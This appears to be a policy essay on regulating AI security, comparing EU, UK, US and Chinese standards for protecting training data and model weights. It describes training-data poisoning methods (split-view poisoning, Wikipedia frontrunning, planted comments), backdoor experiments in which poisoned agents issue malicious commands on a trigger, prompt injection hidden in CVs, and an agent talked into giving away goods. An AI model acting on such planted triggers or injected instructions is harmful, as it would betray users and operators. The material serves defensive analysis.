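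The standard is formally optional, but a separate 2023 regulation requires providers of services to the public that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The 2024 document told providers to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the results when they filed. A company could in theory ignore the recommended standard, but it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way before launching. The document also told providers that build on someone else's model to use one that had already been filed, which puts pressure on the model's developer to file.

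This arrangement gives the regulator much of the power of a compulsory standard while keeping the text easier to change than a law. But a company can't tell from the standard's label how much freedom it has. "Security" here also covers more than protection from attack, since the 96% test checks for illegal and harmful content, including political content.

### One requirement in five versions

Protecting training data from tampering is a good test of these texts because they all cover training data. In Comiter's door camera example, an attacker gets into the stored dataset and replaces some pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob.

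| Text | What it requires | What an assessor can check | Would it reveal the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Measures against data poisoning, where appropriate | Whether the provider has measures and can defend them | Depends on the provider's choices |
| prEN 18282 | Measures from prevention to damage limitation, plus testing and records | Whether each part exists, and the test results | Depends on the measures and the test |
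| UK code | Protection from unauthorised access, and records of where public data came from | Access settings, and the records for a sample of items | Not directly, though it might prevent the swap |
| SP 800-53, applied to training data | Tools that detect unauthorised changes | Whether the tool notices a change the assessor makes | Yes, if the tool was running before the swap |
| China's 2024 document | A manual check of at least 4,000 items, with 96% acceptable | The sample and the pass rate | Almost certainly not |

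The SP 800-53 version is the easiest to test against this attack. The relevant control, SI-7, requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to whatever software and information the organisation specifies. If the organisation specifies training datasets, it can compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each file when it approves the dataset and again before training. Swapping a picture changes the hash. The assessor can alter a file in a test copy and see whether anyone notices. But the control doesn't detect pictures that were already wrong when the first hash was computed, and it doesn't cover training data unless the organisation specifies it.

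The UK code does better with data from the public web. It requires developers to record the data's source, such as the page's address, and when they collected it. An assessor can pick 50 items and ask for their records. The records won't reveal poisoning by themselves, but if someone later reports that a website was serving poisoned text in March, the developer can check whether its data includes any of that text.

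China's rule has the clearest number and is the weakest against tampering. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents in a dataset of one million. A random sample of 4,000 would contain, on average, 4,000 × 250 / 1,000,000 = 1 of them. Even if the reviewer recognised that document, the dataset would pass, because the rule tolerates up to 160 unacceptable items. Comiter's example contains nothing illegal, only ordinary pictures of Bob with the wrong name. This doesn't make it a bad rule for its own purpose, but a designer who borrowed it for its precision would be measuring unacceptable content instead of tampering.

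A compulsory programme could combine a general duty to protect training data with minimum requirements for change detection and records of origin. It could also require each provider to write down a poisoning test and its pass mark before running the test, because a provider that sets the mark afterwards can always pass.

### Agents and the EU's list of attacks

The EU wrote its list when most high-risk systems were expected to label or score things. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the AI Act fits agents poorly because it assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company's role is distinct. But an agent may pick up new tools and act over long periods, with one company's model inside another company's product. They also find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of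 agents.

One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts. In a later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. No one had to poison its data or steal its weights. (A vending machine is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 wouldn't apply, and the same is true of many agents that can do more damage.)

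The list seems a poor fit even for a high-risk agent, such as one that screens job applicants and emails them. If a candidate hides an instruction in a CV, the closest item on the list is "adversarial examples". But prEN 18282 defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which describes a few altered pixels much better than a paragraph of instructions. The list also omits an agent's permissions, which largely determine how much harm a successful attack can do.

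Article 15 can reasonably be read to cover hidden instructions. It says that measures shall "include" those against the listed attacks, so the list is not exhaustive. The general duty of resilience comes before the list, and a hidden instruction is plainly an attempt to alter the system's output. The article also covers any input designed to make a model err, without requiring the change to be small. Recital 76, an explanatory passage reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that attackers may exploit the system's other digital assets or the underlying infrastructure, which could include the tools an agent uses.

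The draft standard prEN 18282 defines both direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instructions, and indirect prompt injection, where they are hidden in a document or web page. Its definition of data poisoning covers material that a system retrieves while running. A provider's restrictions on what an agent may do fit naturally under the subclauses on limiting damage.

I find the reply convincing as law but less so as a guide for assessors.

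## Deciding whether AI suits the task

The requirements described so far protect systems that an organisation has already decided to build. Under the programme in Comiter's Belfer Center report, organisations would also test whether AI suits the task before making that decision. They would record whether to use a system that acts alone, one with some degree of human oversight, or no AI.

### Comiter's five questions

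- **Value.** What economic or social benefit will the system bring? Any estimate is subjective, but the organisation should be able to justify it to an auditor.
- **Ease of attack.** How hard would an attack be? This depends partly on whether an attacker can get the training data, or collect something similar.
- **Damage.** How likely is an attack, and what would it do? Comiter suggests exercises in which testers play the attacker, and talking to police and academics.
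- **Opportunity cost.** What would people lose if the organisation didn't build the system?
- **Alternatives.** Could something other than AI do a similar job at a similar cost? If so, the organisation shouldn't choose AI merely for the sake of innovation.

The value of an AI system and what would be lost without it are nearly the same thing, and both depend on how good the alternative is. It's simpler to estimate the value of each option, including the best one without AI, and compare them. The ease and likelihood of an attack still need separate answers, because an attack can be easy without anyone having a reason to carry it out.

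Comiter gives no formula for weighing the answers, but points to the US road-safety regulator's cost analyses as a model. He wants regulators to write specific tests for the sectors that need the most oversight and general guidelines for the rest.

### An aircraft classifier that an enemy can attack without stealing anything

Suppose a country trains a model to identify an enemy's aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the country collects the data itself, encrypts it and detects every intrusion, the enemy can record the signatures of its own aircraft, train its own model on them and craft an attack against that model. The attack will often work on the country's model too. In the Belfer Center report, Comiter adds that the enemy could alter its aircraft while the country is still collecting data, which would poison the dataset without a break-in.

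Russia did something similar in 2023, when it began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later gave this as an example of a change that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). Moore worried that if retraining a model takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* describes the tyres' effectiveness as unknown.

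Ease of attack counts against AI only if the people or instruments that would replace it are harder to deceive. Comiter's conclusion that AI may not suit the aircraft task doesn't follow until someone has checked this. His own report compares attacks on AI to the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up in England before D-Day, which fooled German analysts studying photographs. The alternatives may well be harder to deceive, since a model can fail because of changes too small for a person to notice, but the test should require evidence of this.

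### Whether a failed filter is worse than no filter

Comiter's other example is the social network's filter for extremist videos. He accepts that it is vulnerable, but argues in the Belfer Center report that a successful attack would at worst make it ineffective, "an outcome no worse than not deploying them in the first place". He considers AI suitable because nothing else can check uploads at the network's scale.

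If a company has come to rely on an AI filter, an attack that defeats it can leave the company worse off than having no filter. Suppose moderators and user reports catch 60 of every 100 extremist videos on a social network. The company installs a filter, the total rises to 95, and the company dismisses most of its moderators. An attacker then gets past the filter, and the remaining staff catch only 20. The network now misses 40 more of every 100 videos than if the company had never bought the filter.

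Comiter gives good reasons to expect this kind of reliance. Earlier in the same report, he calls content filters the first and "in many respects, only line of defense" against extremism online. He also expects attacks on the filters to go unnoticed, because the videos pass through. The company would then have no reason to bring its moderators back. Other systems can depend on the filter too. Large companies sell filtering to smaller websites, which may have no moderators of their own, and a recommendation algorithm might promote any video that the filter has passed.

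An attacker could also make the filter remove things it should keep, for example by poisoning it so that it deletes journalists' footage of a massacre. The network would then be worse off than with no filter, even if nobody had relied on the filter.

AI may still be the right choice here because there is no alternative, but the filter's failures can do harm. The network therefore has to keep enough moderators to cope when it fails, and count their wages as part of the filter's cost.

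### A comparison of three designs

An organisation can compare designs by calculating the same quantity for each:

net yearly value = benefit − running cost − (probability of a successful attack in a year × damage)

Suppose an insurer settles claims for damaged cars from photographs. It could let a model approve claims alone, have staff review the model's decisions, or use only human clerks. The main danger is that a gang learns to doctor photographs so that the model approves false claims. Reviewers wouldn't stop the first few, but they would notice the pattern much sooner than the insurer would with the model alone. Clerks can be fooled too, and the insurer knows from its records that they are fooled on a serious scale about one year in ten. All the figures are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

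| | Full AI | AI with human review | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Running cost | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Damage from a successful attack | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Net value if the yearly probability of an attack on the model is 1% | 9.4 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Net value if it is 10% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

For full AI at 1%, the calculation is 12 − 2 − (0.01 × 60) = 9.4. At 10%, the expected loss rises from 0.6 to 6, and full AI goes from the best option to the worst. The figure for no AI stays the same because the insurer has years of records on fraud against clerks, but it has no comparable records for the model.

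An uncertainty of a factor of ten is realistic. Vassilev and colleagues could list only a handful of poisoning attacks that happened outside the laboratory, far too few to work out a yearly rate for any one kind of system.

The insurer can still use the calculation to find where the ranking changes. Full AI and human review are equally good when 10 − 60p = 8 − 10p, where p is the probability of an attack on the model. That gives p = 4%, or one successful attack every 25 years. Human review is the best option from there until p reaches 35%, when no AI becomes better, so the insurer would make the same choice at 6% as at 20%. If it considers 1% and 10% equally likely, human review is better, at 7.45 against 6.7 for full AI.

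The result depends heavily on the reviewers doing their job. If they approve whatever the model approves, the damage returns to 60 and the insurer still pays them, so the design is $2 million a year worse than full AI, whatever the probability.

The result also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. If it passes two thirds of the damage from attacks on the model to its customers through higher premiums, and counts only the remaining third, full AI comes out ahead even at a probability of 10%, with 8.0 against about 7.7. A compliance programme should therefore require organisations to include harm to outsiders. An average also doesn't show whether the insurer could survive losing $60 million in one year. If it couldn't, it has a reason to choose human review even when the probability is below 4%.

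### Whether existing rules raise the question

The EU's AI Act will require a risk management system for high-risk AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and keep reviewing them throughout the AI system's life. The provider must also test the AI system against measures and thresholds set in advance.

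Article 9 doesn't require anyone to consider whether to use AI. It comes closest in paragraph 5, which requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". A provider that can't get the risk that low shouldn't sell the system. But paragraph 5 doesn't require a comparison with alternatives, so a system can pass even if a simpler method would do the job with less risk. Paragraph 3 limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A weakness that nobody knows how to reduce could arguably fall outside it, even though that weakness might be the best reason not to use AI. The duty also falls on the provider, which has a product to sell, while the hospital or bank that buys the product is better placed to judge what it would do otherwise.

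NIST's voluntary risk management framework is much closer to Comiter's test. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations document the likelihood and size of each impact, then make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. They also take account of "viable non-AI alternative systems". NIST's *Map*, part of the accompanying playbook, adds that financial and reputational interests shouldn't influence the decision, and that an organisation may decide against a system if its risks are too difficult to work out. That last suggestion is useful for the insurer, which might otherwise treat an unknown probability as a low one. NIST is now revising the framework, so a programme that borrows these provisions should copy them out rather than just cite them.

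*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cyber agencies NCSC and CISA published with partners in 2023, tells providers to be confident that the task is "most appropriately addressed using AI" before they choose a design. It doesn't explain how to reach that confidence. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard based on the UK code, requires developers or system operators to document the problem they want to solve, the security risks and their plans for reducing them as part of deciding whether to create the system. That is the right time to do it, but a company could comply without considering any alternatives to AI.

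In guidance released in May, CISA (2026) and five other agencies, from the US and four allied countries, advise organisations to start AI agents on low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving them more autonomy, as TechInformed reports. This is sensible when nobody can estimate the probability of an attack, because it limits the damage while the organisation gains experience. However, a year without a known attack on a trivial task is weak evidence that a more valuable task would be safe, since attackers had little reason to try.

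Industry regulators could give the voluntary guidance more force. MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) proposes that regulated industries set out how they will apply NIST's framework, and that any AI regulation require an "assurance case" before deployment. An assurance case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system has certain safety or security properties in a particular setting. It would give an assessor more to examine than a list of risks, but it would show only that the system was good enough, so a programme would still have to require the comparison with other designs.

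### Testing systems already in use

In the Belfer Center report, Comiter also wanted organisations and regulators to apply the test to AI already in service. They would promptly update any system that proved too vulnerable, and in some cases take it offline until the update was ready. The EU has been more lenient with older systems, and many can stay on sale without meeting the new high-risk duties.

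Once a system is running, the money spent on building it can't be recovered and shouldn't affect the decision. But the old way of working may be gone too, and restoring it would cost money. Suppose the insurer runs the full-AI design and learns that the probability of an attack is about 10%. On the invented figures, going back to clerks would gain it $0.5 million a year, so if hiring and training them cost $4 million, it would take eight years to recover the money. Adding human review at the same cost would pay for itself in 16 months. A test applied after deployment is therefore more likely to support adding oversight than removing the AI, except where a successful attack could kill people.

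### Honest tests and empty ones

A company that writes down a 10% chance of attack and goes ahead has created evidence against itself, and its lawyers may prefer that it write nothing. Comiter's proposed leniency for honest tests is meant to counter this, and he wants regulators to commit to it in advance. (Formal safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions, would go further.)

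Companies could get this leniency just by filling in paperwork, and the easiest way to cheat is to make up probabilities. The insurer's manager can write 1% to justify full AI or 10% to justify human review, and no assessor could prove either figure wrong. A better rule would require companies to give a range, the evidence for it, and the probability at which the decision would change. The assessor could then concentrate on whether the evidence puts the risk below that threshold, which is 4% for the insurer.

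Sometimes the company has made its decision before the test begins. An assessor can check for this by comparing the date of the test with the date of the contract, and by looking at the company's other tests. If all 40 of a company's tests recommended the design that the sponsoring department wanted, the tests probably had no influence. Having someone outside that department sign the decision would help, as would recording which options the company rejected and why.

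Even an honestly conducted test can go out of date. ETSI requires developers and operators to reconsider security risks when they add or change a setting, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security testing. Those triggers would not cover the social network dismissing its moderators, or a small website starting to depend on its filter, because the software stays the same. A programme should require a new suitability test when an organisation cuts the staff who check a system's work, gives an agent access to another tool, or lets a new group of customers depend on the results.

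## Securing training data

An organisation that has decided to use AI has to protect the data its model will learn from. Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures against poisoning but lets the provider choose them. *AI Data Security* (2025) gives more specific advice. The US National Security Agency wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Its advice and Comiter's proposals together yield six requirements: to find out how an adversary could have shaped the data, record where the data came from, check it for changes, limit who can alter or read it, encrypt it, and keep clean copies for retraining.

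All six are practical for a company that collects its own data, such as the vendor of a tumour detector. A developer that trains on the public web is in a harder position, because an attacker can poison the data before the developer collects it.

### How an adversary could have shaped the data

Comiter's Belfer Center report lists questions to ask about every dataset: whether an adversary could have manipulated what it records, whether the adversary knows that someone is collecting it, how people processed it afterwards, and what is wrong or missing. Depending on the answers, the organisation may need to remove suspect items, repeat the processing or collect more data.

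The tumour detector vendor's weakest point might be the contractor that marks the tumours on each scan. If someone there deliberately leaves tumours unmarked, every later control will protect the false labels along with the true ones. The vendor could pay a second firm to mark some of the scans independently, then investigate any disagreements.

Web datasets are exposed to anyone who can publish on the pages they draw from. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. If the owner of an address lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who uses the list later. This attack is called "split-view poisoning". In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that they could have poisoned 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its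 400 million images, for $60.

Their other attack, "frontrunning", exploits Wikipedia's practice of publishing copies of itself at known times. If an attacker makes a false edit just before Wikipedia is copied, the edit ends up in the dataset, even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

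An attacker may not need to buy anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many web pages could carry a planted comment into a language model's training data. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments instead of posting any. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. Of the simulated comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the usual quality filters:

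0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of pages

To get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,500 would have a comment section. Automated posting makes this feasible. But the estimate is based on every comment section being open, so moderators and login requirements would make the attack harder. Advertisements also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but they are useless for poisoning text datasets because the crawler doesn't capture their content.

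### Recording origins and detecting changes

The UK code asks developers to record where and when they collected public data. A full provenance record also covers what anyone has done to the data since. The NSA guidance recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from, so that nobody can secretly change past entries. Records stop few attacks by themselves, but they let a developer exclude sources it already distrusts and remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. If an attacker plants a comment on a respectable newspaper's page, the record will name the newspaper as the source, so developers should also record which pages contain text from the public.

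Hash checks stop split-view poisoning. The dataset's curator publishes a hash of each image along with its address, and developers discard any download that doesn't match. They will also discard some good data, because an image's hash changes when a website recompresses the file.

Hashes don't stop frontrunning, because the false edit is already in the copy when the curator computes the hash. Curators can counter it by copying pages in a random order, or by holding back recent edits until trusted editors have reviewed them. Neither hashes nor these defences help a developer that crawls the web itself, because there is no curator to catch bad edits and no original version to compare with.

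For crawled data, the NSA guidance suggests relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image's caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would defeat an attacker who controls only a few sites. It would work less well for text if an attacker can post the same claim on thousands of other people's pages, as the results of Graf and colleagues suggest.

A hash also fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the stored hash. Digital signatures solve this problem because only the holder of a secret key can produce them. The guidance calls for a signature on the original dataset, and for everyone who revises it to sign the revision. The organisation verifies the stored data before each training run, and if the check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database. In Comiter's door camera example, an intruder who swapped the pictures of Alice and Bob couldn't sign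 the result. An employee with a valid key could still make the swap and sign it, so a programme should also require a second person to approve each change.

Organisations that buy a dataset or download a model depend on the supplier's checks. The agencies advise them to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's data is free from known compromised material. This is a weak promise, because a supplier that never checked its data knows of no compromised material and can honestly sign. A compliance programme should require the supplier to state how it checked the data and what it found.

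### Limiting access, encrypting and keeping copies

Anyone who can change a dataset can poison it, and anyone who can read it can mount input attacks more easily. Few people or programs need both permissions. The training program has to read the data but does not need to change it, and a labelling contractor can label one batch of scans without seeing the rest.

Most of the accounts that need limits belong to software. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the ratio of machine accounts to human ones in companies at more than 80 to 1, counting AI agents, automated workflows and the credentials that programs use to log in to each other. An access review that covers only employees would miss nearly all of these accounts. An agent that cleans web data needs particular attention if it can write to the dataset, since an instruction hidden on a page could make it alter the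 data for an attacker.

Encryption stops someone who steals a drive or intercepts a transfer from reading the data. The NSA guidance recommends AES-256, a standard cipher, and protection during processing as well as in storage and transit. But encryption doesn't detect or remove poisoned examples already in the data, or stop an intruder who takes over an account with access to the keys.

Clean copies of the training data let a developer recover from an attack, though they don't prevent one. They have to be out of reach of the accounts that can edit the working dataset, or an intruder could alter both. If someone tampered with the data after the developer approved it, the developer can restore the approved version and retrain. If the original data was already poisoned, the copy is poisoned too, and the developer first has to use its provenance records to identify and remove the bad source.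 Developers can also save partly trained models and restart from one saved before the poisoned data was used. This helps if that data appeared late in training, but developers usually shuffle web data before training, which spreads the poisoned data across the whole run.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data to teach it to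 produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers also poisoned the fine-tuning data of an existing model so that it would comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

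This undermines a recommendation in the NSA guidance, published five months earlier, to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when there are few of them. In the experiments, a few poisoned samples were enough for the attack to work, even when the clean data was doubled. Continued training on clean data alone did slowly weaken another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. That might be worth doing as an extra precaution, but an assessor shouldn't accept a large volume of clean data as a defence. A programme also shouldn't set its limit on poisoned data as a percentage, because a dataset of 100 million documents that is 99.9% clean still contains 100,000 bad ones.

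Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic fine-tuning. Their results therefore don't show that 250 documents are enough to take control of every model. Anthropic, in its own account of the study, says attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into the dataset. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

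Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make agents do something more dangerous, which was to download and run an attacker's program. They trained agents with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned data, then trained them in three further stages on clean data, as a real developer would.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Requests on which the largest agent issued the malicious command |
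|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | An ordinary folder path containing a company's name | 92.7% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | A rare string of characters | 10.5% |
| 2,500 (0.0005% of the data) | A rare string of characters | 1.4%, in a single training run |

The percentages count a request if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued it, and they performed about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests. So a backdoor can survive clean training and go unnoticed in normal testing, but a reliable one took far more than 250 documents. The researchers didn't test the more effective trigger with only 2,500 documents.

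It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that the folder-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in their smallest agent to 92.7% in their largest. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a rival. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams studied different behaviours and ranges of model size, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for frontier models.

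Known cases of poisoning are still rare. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents from about six months of 2025 into nine categories. Misuse, unreliable outputs and supply-chain problems accounted for 124, which leaves at most nine for poisoning. A good backdoor is hard to notice, so the true number could be higher. Even so, the low count is a reason to start with controls such as signatures and access limits, which are cheap and also protect against other attacks.

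### What filters and spot checks can find

People can't read 100 million documents, so developers use software filters to look for poisoned data. The filter in *TraceGuard* (2026) caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned items across 19 datasets that combined different kinds of media, while three older filters averaged between 7.4% and 46.9%. Results on other data can be much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filtering on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. Most of the filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, and the most promising one missed the majority. An assessor should therefore ask for test results on data and attacks like those the developer faces.

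Filters also flag clean data. *TraceGuard* wrongly flagged 5.4% of it on average. At that rate, a filter would wrongly flag 5.4 million documents in a dataset of 100 million, too many for people to review, so the developer would have to discard them all unread.

A rule could instead ask people to inspect a random sample. Suppose 250 of the 100 million documents are poisoned and reviewers inspect 10,000. The chance that any one document is poisoned is 250 / 100,000,000, or 0.0000025, so:

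chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

If a rule required only this sample, the poisoned dataset would pass about 39 times in 40, even if reviewers recognised every poisoned document they saw. They would need to inspect about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding one. At a minute per document, that would take 20,000 hours, or a year for ten people.

Sampling works much better when the developer knows where to look. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents are among the one million that its provenance records trace to pages with open comment sections. Inspecting a random 10,000 from that group would find at least one poisoned document about 92% of the time. The benefit disappears if the attacker planted them elsewhere.

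Random samples can also reveal whether an organisation follows its own procedures. If a tenth of the items in a dataset have no record of origin, a random sample of 50 will include at least one such item more than 99% of the time. A programme should therefore use random samples to check that controls are working, but should not treat a clean sample as evidence that a dataset contains no poisoned data.

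### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

In the Belfer Center report, Comiter argues that organisations should keep the training data for critical systems private by default, because anyone who has the dataset can build a copy of the model and practise attacks on it. He calls for written policies, well-reasoned exceptions, and encryption tied to particular users so that improper sharing is easier to trace. He recognises that this conflicts with the open-source movement and with US government plans for agencies to share data, and he considers such sharing wrong only where security matters most.

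Keeping training data secret helps most when the data is hard to get elsewhere, as with a large collection of expertly labelled scans, and much less when an attacker can collect something similar, as with the aircraft classifier. Secrecy also does little to stop attackers from poisoning web data, because the attackers in both 2026 experiments needed no access to the developer's dataset or training code. But Graf and colleagues assumed that an attacker could test planted text on publicly released filters, so a developer has a reason to keep its exact filter settings secret, even if it publishes how well the filters work.

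Open data also has security benefits. Because other developers had published their filters and data, Graf and colleagues could measure how many planted comments get past the filters. Souly and colleagues ran some of their experiments on an openly published family of models. Outsiders may also notice poison or false labels that the owner has missed.

Fairness audits also depend on access to training data. An auditor can test whether a finished face-recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than others without seeing the data, but usually needs it to find out whether the cause is too few pictures of a group or careless labels. Comiter himself wants organisations to ask what is missing from their datasets, but a company in a hurry to sell its product may not check carefully.

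One proposed compromise is to give access to the data only to trusted third parties, such as approved auditors and university researchers. They could run their own analyses on the owner's machines and take away only the results. This suits a fairness audit of a particular dataset quite well, and may be the only option for medical scans, which have to stay private anyway to protect patients.

Limiting access to approved researchers is a poor substitute for open research. A small group will think of fewer questions than a whole field would, and others can't easily repeat their work. Each researcher also has an account that an attacker could steal. The arrangement does little good if the company chooses its own auditors and can block publication. An independent body should choose the auditors, and the company should be able to withhold only details that would help an attacker.

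If a developer published the hashes of all its training files, anyone with a known poisoned file could check whether the dataset contained it, including the attacker who made the file. An auditor could instead hold the hashes and answer queries from people with a good reason to ask.

Comiter's default would let the owner of a critical system refuse access to its training data unless someone makes the case for an exception. A better rule would require the owner to show that the data would help an attacker and that the attacker couldn't easily get something similar. An owner that showed both could withhold the data from the public but would have to give independent auditors access.

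## Securing models and the systems that store them

Model weights are easier to guard than training data because the developer makes them itself and few people need to read the file. A frontier model's weights also fill terabytes. Unlike algorithms and ideas, they are too large for anyone to memorise or pass on in conversation, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 specialists.

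Someone who steals a model's weights needs only computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, to run it. The weights themselves may reveal that architecture. The training code also needs protection, because it contains the developer's methods for building the next model and anyone who can change it can plant a backdoor. Both are only as safe as the machines that store, train and run the model, which another company may own.

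### RAND's attack routes and security levels

The best-known guide to the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND (2024) based partly on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others involve bribery, blackmail, a spy who applies for a job, a compromised supplier, or an armed break-in. Attackers have used the vast majority of them in practice, and some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an outsider full control of a computer costs $180.

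An attacker may be able to get in through any one group of routes, so good locks don't make up for bad passwords. A compliance programme therefore shouldn't let organisations pass on their total score across controls.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main measures added |
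|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, multifactor login, software updates, basic encryption |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central stores, a narrow interface to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
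| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted while in use, four layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

The levels rest on expert judgement because defences can't be tested in controlled trials against foreign intelligence agencies. The specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. The specialists agreed more about which measures belong on the list than about which contribute most to security, so a small company that can't afford them all gets little help in deciding which to drop.

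RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its definitions of security levels are still useful to a compliance programme, because "must stop criminal syndicates and insiders" is a much clearer goal than "appropriate security". An assessor can compare an organisation's measures with the list for the relevant level and ask the organisation to justify each gap.

### Work on the highest level

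In 2024, RAND thought that level 5 could not yet be achieved and that the necessary development might take around five years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a later project to write a technical plan and a standard for level 5. The project has more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. According to the research programme MATS, the team has produced a first standard, is building mock data centres with frontier developers, and hopes to have worked out a route to level 5 by 2028.

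RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running a finished model under very tight protection. The design combines software that doesn't change, strict limits on who can enter, and data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such a centre today from proven technology, but recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A chatbot company that updates its software every day couldn't use this design.

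Ordinary data centres also need better standards. In July, NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which studies the threats and gaps and makes some basic recommendations. One gap is in monitoring. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that tools that inspect traffic in an office network may not keep up with the volume inside an AI data centre. A programme that applied an office standard unchanged could therefore require monitoring that the operator has no means of doing.

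### Copies, access and insiders

Every copy of the weights is another target, and a thief can go after the least protected one. Copies accumulate on research machines, in backups and with cloud providers. The developer should keep an inventory of them, and an assessor can test it by scanning the organisation's storage for very large files missing from the list.

Most people who work with a model don't need direct access to its weights. A researcher can submit a job through a narrow interface that runs the model and returns the results without letting the researcher copy the weights. Some of RAND's specialists thought the weights couldn't be safe unless access was limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut was neither feasible nor justified. A good interface eases this disagreement because it lets many people use the model while very few can copy it. Where someone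 does need direct access, a second person should have to approve it, so that one stolen password or one bribed engineer isn't enough to steal the weights.

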